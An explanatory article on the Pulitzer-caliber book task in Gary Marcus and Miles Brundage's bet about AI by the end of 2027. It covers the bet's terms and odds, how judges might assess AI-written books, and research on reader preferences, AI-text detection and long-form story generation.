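# The Pulitzer-caliber book task in the Marcus–Brundage bet on AI by the end of 2027

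## What did Marcus and Brundage bet, and where did the book task come from?

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a public bet about what artificial intelligence would be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus is a scientist who has written several books on the mind and on AI, and a prominent sceptic of generative AI. Brundage is an AI policy researcher who expects AI to progress fast. He had left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that October after six years there. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms of the bet, which covers ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of them by the deadline, and otherwise Marcus wins.

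The seventh task reads: "With little or no human involvement, write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction." The Pulitzer Prizes are annual American awards for fiction, several kinds of nonfiction book, journalism and other arts. Because the task requires both fiction and nonfiction, a superb novel alone would not be enough.

The AI systems that write prose today, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. Most people get text from these models by prompting, which means giving a model instructions and examples without changing the model itself.

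Marcus and Brundage sort the ten tasks into three levels. Four are things one might expect of an ordinary adult:

- following a new film and summarising it without spoilers or inventions
- reading a new novel and answering questions that go beyond the literal text
- writing short biographies and obituaries free of made-up facts
- picking up almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two of the tasks need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases, and writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description. The remaining four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". They are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

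Both men agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence rather than skill at one thing. Ten unrelated systems, each built for a single task, would therefore not count, though some tailoring to a task is allowed. Each task has a rough cost limit, and a panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the outcome.

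### The origin of the wording

The ten tasks come from two lists that Marcus had made earlier, both while arguing with Elon Musk. In 2022 Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus replied with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and offered a bet. Marcus then settled on five tests with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University: understanding films, understanding novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing long bug-free programs and converting proofs. None of the tests required an AI to write a novel. According to Fortune (2022), an AI would have to pass at least three of the five to count as AGI. (The text of the 2024 bet dates its older source to 2023, but *Fortune* printed this list in June 2022.)

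Marcus added writing two years later. In April 2024 Musk predicted AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus challenged him to bet on it. The initial offer was $1 million, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised it to $10 million. Musk did not reply. A few days after the prediction, still in April, Marcus published the essay *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, where the book task first appears.

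The book task is so hard because Marcus's essay offered it as one of several counterexamples to a claim by Musk. As Marcus understood it, Musk claimed that AI would soon do any intellectual work that any human can do. A single task that the very best people can do and AI cannot would disprove that. Marcus listed eleven things that ordinary people do, including driving in an unfamiliar place, babysitting and cleaning a stranger's house. He then added three that some of the most skilled humans can do "at least occasionally": writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries.

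For the bet with Brundage, the two men dropped every task that requires physical action, because they did not want the result to depend on advances in hardware and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. That removed the cooking test from the 2022 list and seven of the eleven everyday items from the 2024 list. Ten tasks remained, counting the film test, which was on both lists, only once.

Marcus and Brundage made two changes to the essay's book task for the bet. One was to put the words "with little or no human involvement" in front of it, as they also did for the screenplay and discovery tasks but for none of the other seven. The essay didn't need the phrase because it was describing what people can do. The bet is about machines, and without the phrase, a novel whose writer used a model for research or a first draft might count as a success for AI.

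The words "at least occasionally" are also missing from the bet, which may matter. In the essay, humans counted as able to write great books because they occasionally succeed. That seems right, since few prizewinning authors produce a prizewinner every time. The bet doesn't specify whether occasional success is enough for AI too. A reader who commented under Marcus and Brundage's post argued that, with nothing said about repeatability, the bet was open to cherry-picking, and one lucky legal brief without an invented case might pass.

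The only standard for the book task is the adjective "Pulitzer-caliber", with no note to clarify it. Other tasks are defined more carefully. An amendment makes the *New York Times* the standard for the length and quality of the biographies and obituaries. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, a note narrowed it to proofs that rest on already formalised mathematics and defined success as 20 out of 20 test papers. The coding task excludes programs pieced together from existing libraries.

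A counterexample to Musk is also an odd test of general intelligence. Marcus picked these three achievements because almost nobody can reach them, so almost every human would fail them too. Another commenter objected that success on books, screenplays or discoveries would show substantially more than AGI, something verging on superintelligence. The eight-of-ten rule softens the objection because an AI can miss two tasks and still pass, but three of the tasks are of this kind, so it would still have to succeed at one or more of them.

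### The stakes and the odds

If AI falls short of eight tasks, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If AI reaches eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Those are odds of ten to one against Brundage, and they imply a demanding level of confidence. Call the probability of at least eight successes *p*. Taking the sums at face value, Brundage's expected gain is

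2,000 × *p* − 20,000 × (1 − *p*),

which is zero when *p* = 10/11, or about 91%. Anyone less confident than that would expect to lose by taking Brundage's side.

The same calculation tells us very little about Marcus's beliefs. His side of the bet is favourable if AI's chance of succeeding is anything below 91%, so even someone who put that chance at 80% should have been happy to take it. An update to the post says that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers should not "infer Gary's beliefs" from them.

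Neither man can keep any winnings, though. Both pledged to donate their own sum whoever wins, and the winner chooses where both donations go. If Brundage wins, he still gives away his $20,000, but to a charity he has picked. Compared with each man giving the same amount to his own favourite cause, Brundage could gain a say over $2,000 or lose his say over $20,000. The ratio is still ten to one, so the 91% threshold still holds. But losing control over a donation hurts less than losing the money, and hardly at all if the other man's charity is a good one, so 91% is not a precise measure of what Brundage believed in December 2024.

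### What the book task can decide

Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of the ten tasks, so the book task decides the bet only if AI can perform exactly seven of the other nine. If it can perform more than seven of those, Brundage wins regardless of the book task, and if it can perform fewer, he loses regardless.

Books and screenplays seem likely to succeed or fail together, since both require long, original, finished writing at the level of the top prizes. If both fail, Brundage needs AI to succeed at all eight other tasks, including Nobel-caliber discoveries made with little or no human involvement. If discoveries fail too, Marcus wins even if AI flawlessly completes the ordinary tasks, the expert tasks and the proof task, so Brundage needs at least one of the three elite achievements from the 2024 essay.

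To break even, Brundage needs a 91% chance that at least eight of the ten tasks succeed. If the tasks were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need a chance of about 89%. If the book and screenplay tasks were certain to fail, each of the remaining eight would need a chance of nearly 99%. These figures are rough, because some tasks are likelier to succeed than others and a general advance in AI would probably help with several at once. Brundage can still win without the book task, but losing it would use up one of his two allowed failures, and he would probably use up the other if screenplays proved as hard.

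### Forecasts and running tallies

Forecasters initially expected Marcus to win. In January 2025, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%, with 54 people taking part. Taken at face value, those odds give Brundage an expected loss of about $16,000. The forecast is nearly two years old and predates the models of 2025 and 2026. In related questions, forecasters put the chance of AI reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030 at 99%, and of AI converting arbitrary proofs before 2030 at 90%. Those questions allow two more years than the bet does, but the forecasts suggest that the pessimism came from the other tasks or the deadline, rather than from doubt that AI would learn to read a novel.

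A day after the bet, Marcus forecast with high confidence in *Review of past predictions* that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and added that he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. In December 2025, he wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that this forecast had come true because no system had solved more than four, "or maybe any". He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

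In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts on the forum LessWrong, the blogger jessicata marked the four-task prediction correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. A commenter added that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could probably pass the coding task. Nobody in that exchange suggested that AI could pass the book task. The review also includes Brundage's 2025 forecast of something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. If that comes true, it would not be surprising for AI to pass eight of the ten tasks, but literature could still be an exception to "most respects".

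Marcus's count had, if anything, gone down by September 2026, when he wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) that the number of the ten tasks AI has solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He also named Pulitzer-worthy novels among the things that the smartest people can do and machines still struggle with. His count deserves some caution because he is a party to the bet, the remark is a single line with no task-by-task reasoning, and "solved" may be stricter than the bet's wording, "can perform". His view on books, at least, has been steady since April 2024.

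Two months later, in November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library Mathlib had verified the result.

The judges must decide how this affects the discovery and proof tasks, but Marcus's reaction is also relevant to the book task. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have found it alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. The discovery task and the book task both include the phrase "with little or no human involvement". If months of expert guidance count against a proof, they would presumably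 also count against a novel that a gifted editor had guided through many drafts, however good the novel was.

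## How could judges decide that a book is Pulitzer-caliber and that an AI wrote it?

A panel of judges will have to decide most questions about the book task, including how much human guidance is too much. Marcus and Brundage named no judges in the post announcing the bet. They gave the panel "broad discretion", and it can consult anyone and spend months deciding, so the verdict may not come until well into 2028.

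The panel has to establish whether the task was technically feasible for AI by the end of 2027 with modest resources, which Marcus and Brundage put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The two did not want AI to fail a task just because nobody had tried it, perhaps for lack of a market. This could matter for books, since a company probably has more to gain from a system that writes software than from one that writes a great novel. If AI has not written a Pulitzer-caliber book by 31 December 2027, Brundage can still argue that it could have.

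That argument would be hard to win without a book to show, though. Excellent chapters are weak evidence of an excellent novel, because much of what makes a novel good only emerges over its whole length. The judges would probably need finished books, either existing ones or ones written for a test. They could run the test in early 2028 on systems from 2027, as long as the companies still made those systems available. The bet's wording requires only that the systems "exist", so an unreleased model might qualify if the judges could get access to it.

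The bet bars single-task systems but doesn't specify how much tailoring it allows. A general model with detailed instructions for planning and revising a novel seems acceptable. Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on a chosen set of texts, is a harder case. Brundage could compare a model fine-tuned on prizewinning novels to a novelist who has read a lot of them. Marcus could reply that the model had become a single-task system if the extra training made it worse at everything else. The judges would decide this too, since they may rule on how general a system is.

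### What the Pulitzer Prizes measure

The Pulitzer Prizes offer the panel only a loose standard. According to the Pulitzer Prizes' *Frequently Asked Questions*, there are "no set criteria" beyond a short definition of each category, and the juries and the board decide what makes a work "distinguished". Under the 2027 definitions in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Books Submission FAQ, Guidelines and Requirements*, fiction must be "distinguished fiction by an American author, preferably dealing with American life". General nonfiction must be "distinguished and appropriately documented", be by an American author, and not fit any other category. History, biography and memoir have their own prizes, so four of the six book prizes are for nonfiction, and an AI would have several routes to the nonfiction half of the task.

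Daniel Kraus won the 2026 fiction prize for *Angel Down*, a First World War novel written as a single sentence that mixes allegory, magical realism and science fiction. Kraus had long written fantasy, horror and young adult novels, as Italie (2026) noted in *Daniel Kraus' 'Angel Down' and Bess Wohl's 'Liberation' are among Pulitzer winners*. An AI's book therefore wouldn't have to be conventional literary realism to meet the standard. The general nonfiction prize went to Brian Goldstone's *There Is No Place for Us*, about homeless working families in America. The citation, reproduced in Shelf Awareness' *2026 Pulitzer Prize Winners* (2026), called it "a feat of reportage, analysis and storytelling". Jill Lepore won the history prize for *We the People*, about why the US Constitution is so hard to amend.

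A jury of writers and critics reads the entries for each prize and nominates three finalists. The board, made up mostly of journalists, then reads the finalists and votes. Under the Pulitzer Prizes' *2026 Plan of Award* (2026), the jury lists its three nominations in alphabetical order, expresses no preference, and explains why each one merits a Pulitzer. The board can withhold the prize if no book wins a majority. It can also choose an entry that the jury did not nominate if three-fourths of the board votes to do so, according to a Pulitzer fact sheet.

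Luck plays a large part, too. In *Book prizes don't work how you think*, the novelist Rebecca Makkai describes judging six prizes in eight years, including chairing the 2026 Pulitzer fiction jury. That jury had five members and nearly 600 books to consider. For big prizes, judges usually divide up the first round of reading, so a book can drop out because one person disliked it or read it on a bad day. Makkai also notes that the jury always has a fourth choice, after its three finalists, that the public never hears about. It would be odd to call the third book Pulitzer-caliber but not the fourth.

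The board and the jury can also disagree. In 2012 the fiction jury nominated books by Denis Johnson, Karen Russell and David Foster Wallace, and the board gave the prize to none of them. In 2025 the board gave it to Percival Everett's *James*, which was not among the jury's three finalists. Something similar seems to have happened with the 2026 memoir prize. The Pulitzer Prizes' *The 2026 Pulitzer Prize Announcement* (2026) lists three memoir finalists besides the winner, Yiyun Li's *Things in Nature Merely Grow*, while most book categories that year had two. As Makkai explained, a third finalist besides the winner is a sign that the board did something unusual.

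Winning therefore seems too strict a test of caliber. A better test is whether a book is as good as the usual finalists, since the jury has to say that each finalist merits the prize. Marcus could argue that the book must be as good as the winners, since the bet's standard is the limits of the most proficient humans. Brundage could argue for a looser standard, such as matching the books on the private list of about twenty that Makkai says judges often reach before the final cuts. With 600 entries, the finalists are the top 0.5% and the list of twenty is the top 3%. Both standards are demanding, particularly since publishers have already accepted nearly all of the entries.

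Being eligible, though, proves almost nothing about quality. Anyone can enter a qualifying book for $75, and self-published books qualify if they are available in print. The author must be a US citizen or permanent resident, or have long had a primary home in the country. A language model meets none of these conditions, so a book written only by a model would presumably be ineligible, however good it was. If "Pulitzer-caliber" meant "able to win a Pulitzer", AI would fail the task on a technicality, which can't be what the two men intended.

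The award schedule is another reason not to use the real prize. The 2027 awards are for books published in 2026, and entries closed on 15 October. Books published in 2027 will compete for the 2028 awards, which the board should announce that spring, after the bet's deadline but perhaps before the panel's verdict.

### Disclosing the use of AI

The Pulitzer board has required journalism entrants to disclose any use of AI since 2024. That year, five of the 45 journalism finalists disclosed using AI, according to Nieman Lab's *Five of this year's Pulitzer finalists are AI-powered* (2024). The board never considered restricting AI because it did not want to discourage newsrooms from trying new technology. In 2026, a record eight winners and finalists disclosed AI use, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*. In the article's examples,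 journalists used AI for research: summarising public documents, searching leaked ones, translating a diary and checking a classification that reporters had made by hand.

Marjorie Miller, who administers the prizes, gave "writing and editing stories" as an example of where AI might be inappropriate. She was speaking about journalism, but The Decoder also reported that the disclosure rule would extend to book entries from the following year. The Pulitzer Prizes' *2027 Pulitzer Prize Contest Open to Drama Entries* (2026) already requires playwrights to state whether they used AI tools and how the tools contributed to the finished work. Books and plays share an entry website, but the published guidelines for books do not mention AI.

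Disclosure would not ban an AI's book, but it would make the real prize a poor test of one. Jurors who knew that a model had written a novel might reject it out of disapproval, and nobody could tell whether they had done so or had simply judged the novel weak. The panel would learn more from readers who did not know that a model had written it.

### Who wrote it?

A text is AI-generated if its wording came mainly from a model, and AI-assisted if a person wrote most of it and the model helped with research, ideas, structure or correction. The book task requires an AI-generated book. But a person can shape such a book a great deal without writing much of it, by supplying the plot, rejecting weak chapters or telling the model what to fix.

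Literary prizes have started to make similar distinctions. The Caine Prize, for short stories by African writers, bars AI-generated text from its 2027 competition even if a person has edited or rewritten it, but allows grammar and spelling tools, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). The organisers need a writer's consent before they run a story through an AI detector such as Pangram, which is software that estimates whether a model wrote a text.

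Unlike prize organisers, who want to keep AI out of human writing, the panel has to make sure that no person helped write the AI's book. If a gifted novelist rewrote a model's draft, the result would not qualify for the Caine Prize, and it would not count for Brundage either. Detectors are also less useful to the panel, because even a perfectly accurate one could only show that the sentences came from a model. To find out who thought of the ending, or how many worse versions somebody threw away, the judges need a record of how the book was made.

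The allowance of ten person-weeks, or about 400 working hours, complicates this because an editor could transform a novel in that time. Brundage might argue that using the allowance can't break the rules, since the two men granted it for every task. Marcus might argue that "little or no human involvement" is a further limit, which they attached to only three tasks. I think Marcus has the better argument, because otherwise the phrase would have no effect. The two clauses are compatible if people may spend the ten person-weeks preparing the system but must then leave it alone while it writes.

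Choosing between drafts is a subtler kind of involvement. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes just under seven hours to read, so one person could read about 60 drafts in ten weeks. Suppose that each draft has a 1% chance of being Pulitzer-caliber. The chance that at least one of the 60 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^60,

or about 45%. A system that fails 99 times in 100 would then have almost even odds, given a reader who never misses the good one. Brundage could point out that publishers and juries also choose from piles of manuscripts, and nobody says that they wrote the winner. Marcus could answer that knowing which draft is good is a large part of literary talent, and here a person would be supplying it. Letting the system choose its own best draft would meet both points. Computing costs would hardly limit it: even at $100 a draft, $1 million would pay for 10,000.

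### How many books, and what kind?

The task calls for "books", in the plural, which one novel and one work of nonfiction would literally satisfy. That reading favors Brundage. Marcus could argue that the task describes an ability, and that a system with that ability should be able to write several of each.

A related problem is whether AI must succeed reliably. The tasks on reading novels and writing code include the word "reliably", but the book task doesn't, which suggests that an occasional success is enough. Marcus's best reply is that a system "can perform" a task only if it can do so when asked, and one success among thousands of attempts might be a fluke.

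Nonfiction raises a fairness problem, because a book like Goldstone's depends on reporting about people's lives. Since the bet leaves out physical action, Brundage could argue that an AI shouldn't fail because it can't visit a homeless shelter. Marcus could respond that the two men removed whole tasks because they required physical action, but kept this one without exempting fieldwork. An AI could also conduct interviews by phone or email. If a person did the interviews, that would be substantial human involvement, even if the model wrote every word.

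A history or biography that draws on digitised documents would avoid most of this. The Pulitzers honour such books and the bet only says "non-fiction", so one would probably count. Human authors choose the kind of nonfiction that suits them best, though Marcus might still object to letting the AI do the same.

### An illustrative judging protocol

Judges could remove many of these ambiguities by agreeing on a test in advance. The protocol below is only an example, and its numbers are open to argument.

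1. **Log the writing.** Engineers spend up to ten person-weeks preparing a system and then hand it over to the panel. The judges give it a one-line subject for each book, and nobody intervenes after that. A log records every instruction, draft and source. This settles what the ten weeks are for and how much people contributed, and it lets the judges inspect how specialised the system is.
2. **Fix the number of books and drafts.** The system writes three novels and three works of nonfiction, with at most 20 drafts of each, and chooses which draft to submit. It has to succeed with two of the three in each group. This settles the questions about plurals, reliability and choosing between drafts.
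3. **Read the books blind.** Five writers and critics rank each AI book in a set of eight, without knowing which one it is. The other seven are three recent Pulitzer finalists and four well-reviewed books that were not finalists. The AI book passes if at least four of the five readers put it in the top half. This gives "Pulitzer-caliber" a definite meaning.
4. **Check the facts.** Checkers trace 200 randomly chosen claims in each work of nonfiction to their sources, and do the same for the human books in the set. The AI book must be at least as accurate. This gives a meaning to "appropriately documented".

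A mediocre system would be very unlikely to pass. If readers ranked the books at random, each AI book would have a 19% chance of passing, and the system would have a 9% chance of getting two out of three books to pass. Its chance of doing so in both fiction and nonfiction would be below 1%, even before the fact-check.

However, a system whose books are all as good as the finalists could still fail. Suppose that each reader puts a book of that quality in the top half 80% of the time, and that the readers' errors are independent. Each book then passes 74% of the time, and the system passes in both fiction and nonfiction only 69% of the time. More readers would help, but they would make the test slower and more expensive.

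The fact-check could also miss errors. If the checkers found no errors among 200 claims, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the book's claims were false. A book with 5,000 claims could therefore still contain up to about 75 errors.

Any protocol of this kind would leave some ambiguities. Readers who follow literary fiction would recognise *Angel Down* from its first page, so the panel would need finalists that its readers didn't know. Readers might also recognise a model's style and mark it down for it. Marcus and Brundage would have to agree on who the readers are, which could decide the result, because experts and general readers have reacted differently to AI prose. They would also have to decide whether to allow nonfiction without fieldwork. Because the bet is about what was feasible, one system's failure wouldn't settle it, and Brundage could still say that a different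 system, or the same one with better preparation, would have passed.

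## What do tests show about AI prose and book-length writing?

The choice of readers matters because experts and the general public can reach opposite verdicts on the same AI prose. The best evidence comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, then hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing, to compete with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each writer or model wrote up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Marilynne Robinson. For each excerpt, writers and models received the same 20 sample passages, description of the author's style and detailed account of what should happen.

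Readers then chose the better written of two excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing who or what wrote either. The 28 writers served as expert readers, never judging their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. In separate trials, readers also saw the real author's passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style.

At first the models had only the instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the passage. To keep the comparison fair, they left out the passages that the test excerpts imitated.

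| Readers | AI method | Odds ratio, quality | Chance of choosing AI, quality | Odds ratio, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Prompting | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 |
| General | Prompting | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 |
| Experts | Fine-tuning | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 |
| General | Fine-tuning | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 |

An odds ratio above 1 favours AI, and one below 1 favours the human writers. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability *p*, the odds of choosing it are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds of choosing the human one are (1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing one by the other gives

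odds ratio = (*p*/(1 − *p*))².

For an odds ratio of 1.87, *p*/(1 − *p*) is the square root of 1.87, or about 1.37, so *p* is 1.37/2.37, or 58%.

With prompting alone, experts chose the human excerpt almost three times out of four, while general readers leaned towards the AI's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's excerpts. The experts' preference was modest, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 63%. General readers' preference was clearer on average, but they hardly agreed with one another about individual excerpts.

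Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing clichés. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and it never flagged a human excerpt. Among the prompted excerpts, the experts tended to prefer those that Pangram rated less likely to be AI-generated. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship, and most of it remains unexplained.

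*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to report the same experiment, with the same number of writers and authors, the same models and a smaller group of 131 general readers, so it shouldn't count as a second success for AI. It adds the readers' reasons for their preferences. General readers praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow, while experts looked at narrative voice, characters' inner lives and imagery. In interviews, 21 of the writers discussed learning that they had preferred AI excerpts, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

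These results are still a long way from a Pulitzer-caliber book. The real authors had already invented the voices and events, so the models mostly had to supply sentences, and a jury would be unlikely to reward a skilful pastiche of Marilynne Robinson. The human competitors were also writing pastiche, for $75 an excerpt, rather than their own best work. The fine-tuning result rests on 30 AI excerpts, and a 450-word excerpt is less than half a percent of a 100,000-word novel. But the three models date from 2024, so the prompting results probably understate what current models can do.

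### Newer reader tests and AI detectors

General readers have continued to like AI prose. In a blind *New York Times* quiz in March 2026, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, according to a later version of the paper by Chakrabarty and colleagues. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude both wrote the AI passages and chose the human ones, not all of which were especially good. The passages were also short and isolated, so they needed no sustained coherence, as FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) noted.

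Tests with whole stories have similar results but use very few stories. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) gave 20 readers two stories by GPT-4o and one by Alberto Moravia, and the AI stories scored slightly higher. In a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, 1,682 adults rated AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Each person read one of only six stories, three of them by ChatGPT, according to a press report quoted in the forum thread *Study: AI-generated stories rated better quality than human-written ones*.

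That study was not blind, because the researchers told participants who had written each story, sometimes falsely. People gave higher ratings when they believed the author was human. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes the same effect across poems and stories of many kinds. A bigger limitation is that none of these newer tests had expert readers judge a 2026 model's fiction.

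It is also getting harder to hide that AI wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on about 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1 and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated ones. Of 9,687 human documents, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. A juror could therefore identify most AI texts with a single prompt. Text from a model fine-tuned on a specific author might still evade detection, as it did with an earlier version of Pangram.

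Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could tell who had come up with a text's ideas (its claims, events and organisation, not its wording). Claude Fable 5.2 was right for 97% of a sample of 860 documents. This could help a panel work out whether a person had supplied an AI novel's plot. But the documents in the full collection averaged only about 750 words, and a single twist supplied by a person would be much harder to spot in a whole novel.

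### Plot and structure

AI stories differ from human ones in plot as well as in wording. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The collection, including the original stories, had over 61,000 stories averaging about 4,750 words.

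To get past surface style, the researchers had GPT-5.1 reduce a sample of stories to structured notes on elements such as character, plot and time. GPT-5.1 then compared notes on stories written from the same prompt and proposed questions that might separate human from AI writing, such as how often the narrative jumps in time. This produced 304 features. The researchers discarded 47 that depended on style, and another model answered the remaining questions for every story. A simple classifier trained on those answers scored 93.2% at telling human stories from AI ones, on a measure that gives equal weight to both kinds. With the style features included, it scored 96.0%.

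Some of the largest differences were these:

| Share of stories in which… | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| the narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| there are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| the protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| the protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

Editing the prose barely helped the AI stories pass as human. The researchers had Gemini rewrite clichés, purple prose and redundant explanation in 278 of its own stories, and the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. An AI system could improve its prose style and still write plots that are recognisably AI.

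AI stories can be recognisable without being bad. A great novel can have a single plot told in chronological order, and about half of the human narrators explained their themes too. Nobody in the study rated the stories for quality. The comparison was also a little unfair to the models, because editors had selected and improved the human stories, while the AI stories were closer to first drafts.

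Explaining the theme looks like a real weakness, since a good editor would often cut the explanation. The lack of variety may matter more. Among the six stories written from each prompt, the human one was the most unusual 58% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. But Brundage needs only the best AI stories to be original, and 7% of AI stories were among the most unusual tenth of the whole collection.

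Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, tries to explain why plots are so hard for models. The essay describes an "AI-Fiction Paradox": developers have taken serious legal risks to train models on modern books, yet the models still struggle to write compelling long fiction. Elkins gives three reasons:

- **Causation.** A good plot turn is surprising when it happens but seems inevitable afterwards. A model that writes from beginning to end commits to each sentence before it has written the events that the sentence should prepare for.
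- **Reinterpretation.** Later events change what earlier details mean, as when a forgettable dinner guest turns out to be the murderer.
- **Emotion.** Individual words, sentences and scenes all have to build towards the emotional shape of the whole book.

StoryScope gives the argument about reinterpretation some support, since it found that human stories had revelations that forced readers to rethink earlier scenes more often than AI stories did. Elkins also cites the NoCha test, in which models judged whether claims about novels were true. They were right 59.8% of the time when a sentence or so was enough to check the claim, but only 41.6% when they had to reason about the whole book. But NoCha tested reading rather than writing, and it predates the current models.

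The main problem with the argument is that it mostly applies to writing a book in one pass. Human novelists also write one sentence at a time, but they plan beforehand and revise afterwards, and a model can do both. The emotional flatness of AI stories may also be fixable, since Elkins cites a study in which explicit guidance on story arcs and turning points improved results by more than 40%. Elkins accepts that claims about what models "cannot do" may reflect how people use them, and reports that the best results so far came from a process that involved a person. That counts against Brundage's side of the bet, because the book task allows little or no human involvement.

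The paradox is also less puzzling than it sounds. Many people who have read a thousand novels can't write a good one. About two-thirds of the titles in Books3, one of the collections Elkins discusses, are nonfiction, and developers may have wanted books for reasons unrelated to fiction.

### Writing at book length

Software can take over some of the planning and checking that a novelist does. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, built a system called NSTAgent that gets stories of up to 100,000 words out of existing models without any further training. It works as follows:

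1. **Plan the book.** The model writes a premise and an outline, with a description and target length for each chapter. The outline then stays fixed.
2. **Write a chapter.** The model gets the outline and a compact record of the story so far, but not the earlier chapters themselves. It can search or reread those chapters and correct factual slips in them. If the new chapter misses its target length by more than 20%, the model has to rewrite it.
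3. **Update the record.** The record covers each character's current situation, past events that aren't in the outline, and promises that the story has yet to keep, such as a planted clue. The model revises the characters' entries, adds new events and promises, and deletes promises that it has now kept.
4. **Repeat for every chapter.** A 100,000-word story has 40 chapters and costs about $1.32 to write with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

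Wan and Chen compared NSTAgent with a simpler system that used the same outline but relied on a summary rewritten after each chapter. An AI judge checked roughly the last 10,000 words of each story against everything that came before and counted the contradictions. In the 100,000-word stories, NSTAgent had 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words with either of two underlying models, while the summary system had 11.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. In 10,000-word stories written with GPT-5.6 Luna, the two systems had about the same rate, so NSTAgent's detailed record seems to matter more as a story grows.

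Seven contradictions per 10,000 words would still add up to about 70 in a 100,000-word novel, if the rate is similar throughout and the judge's complaints are fair. NSTAgent can plan a twist in the outline and plant clues for it, but if a better ending emerges in chapter 30, it can't go back, as a novelist would, to change the outline or rework the opening to prepare for it.

*From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) describes Magnet, a system that lets the plot emerge from the characters instead. A separate AI agent plays each character and proposes what that character will do next. A critic sends back actions that are vague, repetitive or out of character, and a narrator chooses among the rest and writes the next paragraph. The story has no fixed outline, only a current goal that the system replaces when the characters achieve it or get stuck.

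This approach might produce more surprising plots, but it makes it harder to write an ending that seems inevitable. The researchers found that successive goals became repetitive after about 40 steps, so Magnet then moves the story into a new area, for example from a conflict at work to one in the family. In 100-page stories of 50,000 to 60,000 words, two AI editors made an average of 86 criticisms of Magnet's work, compared with 201 for stories from a single model. Magnet's average overall score was 79.6 out of 100, close to the 78.7 for StoryBox, an earlier system with several agents. Each average covers only five stories.

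### What AI judges can measure

AI judges are useful for finding specific faults, such as a dead character who reappears or a clue that leads nowhere, but they miss some of these faults in long texts. When a judge read whole stories by an earlier version of NSTAgent, the rate of contradictions it reported fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again by about 40% between 50,000 and 100,000. The rate fell because the judge was overlooking more errors, not because the writing had improved, so Wan and Chen had it concentrate on the final chapters.

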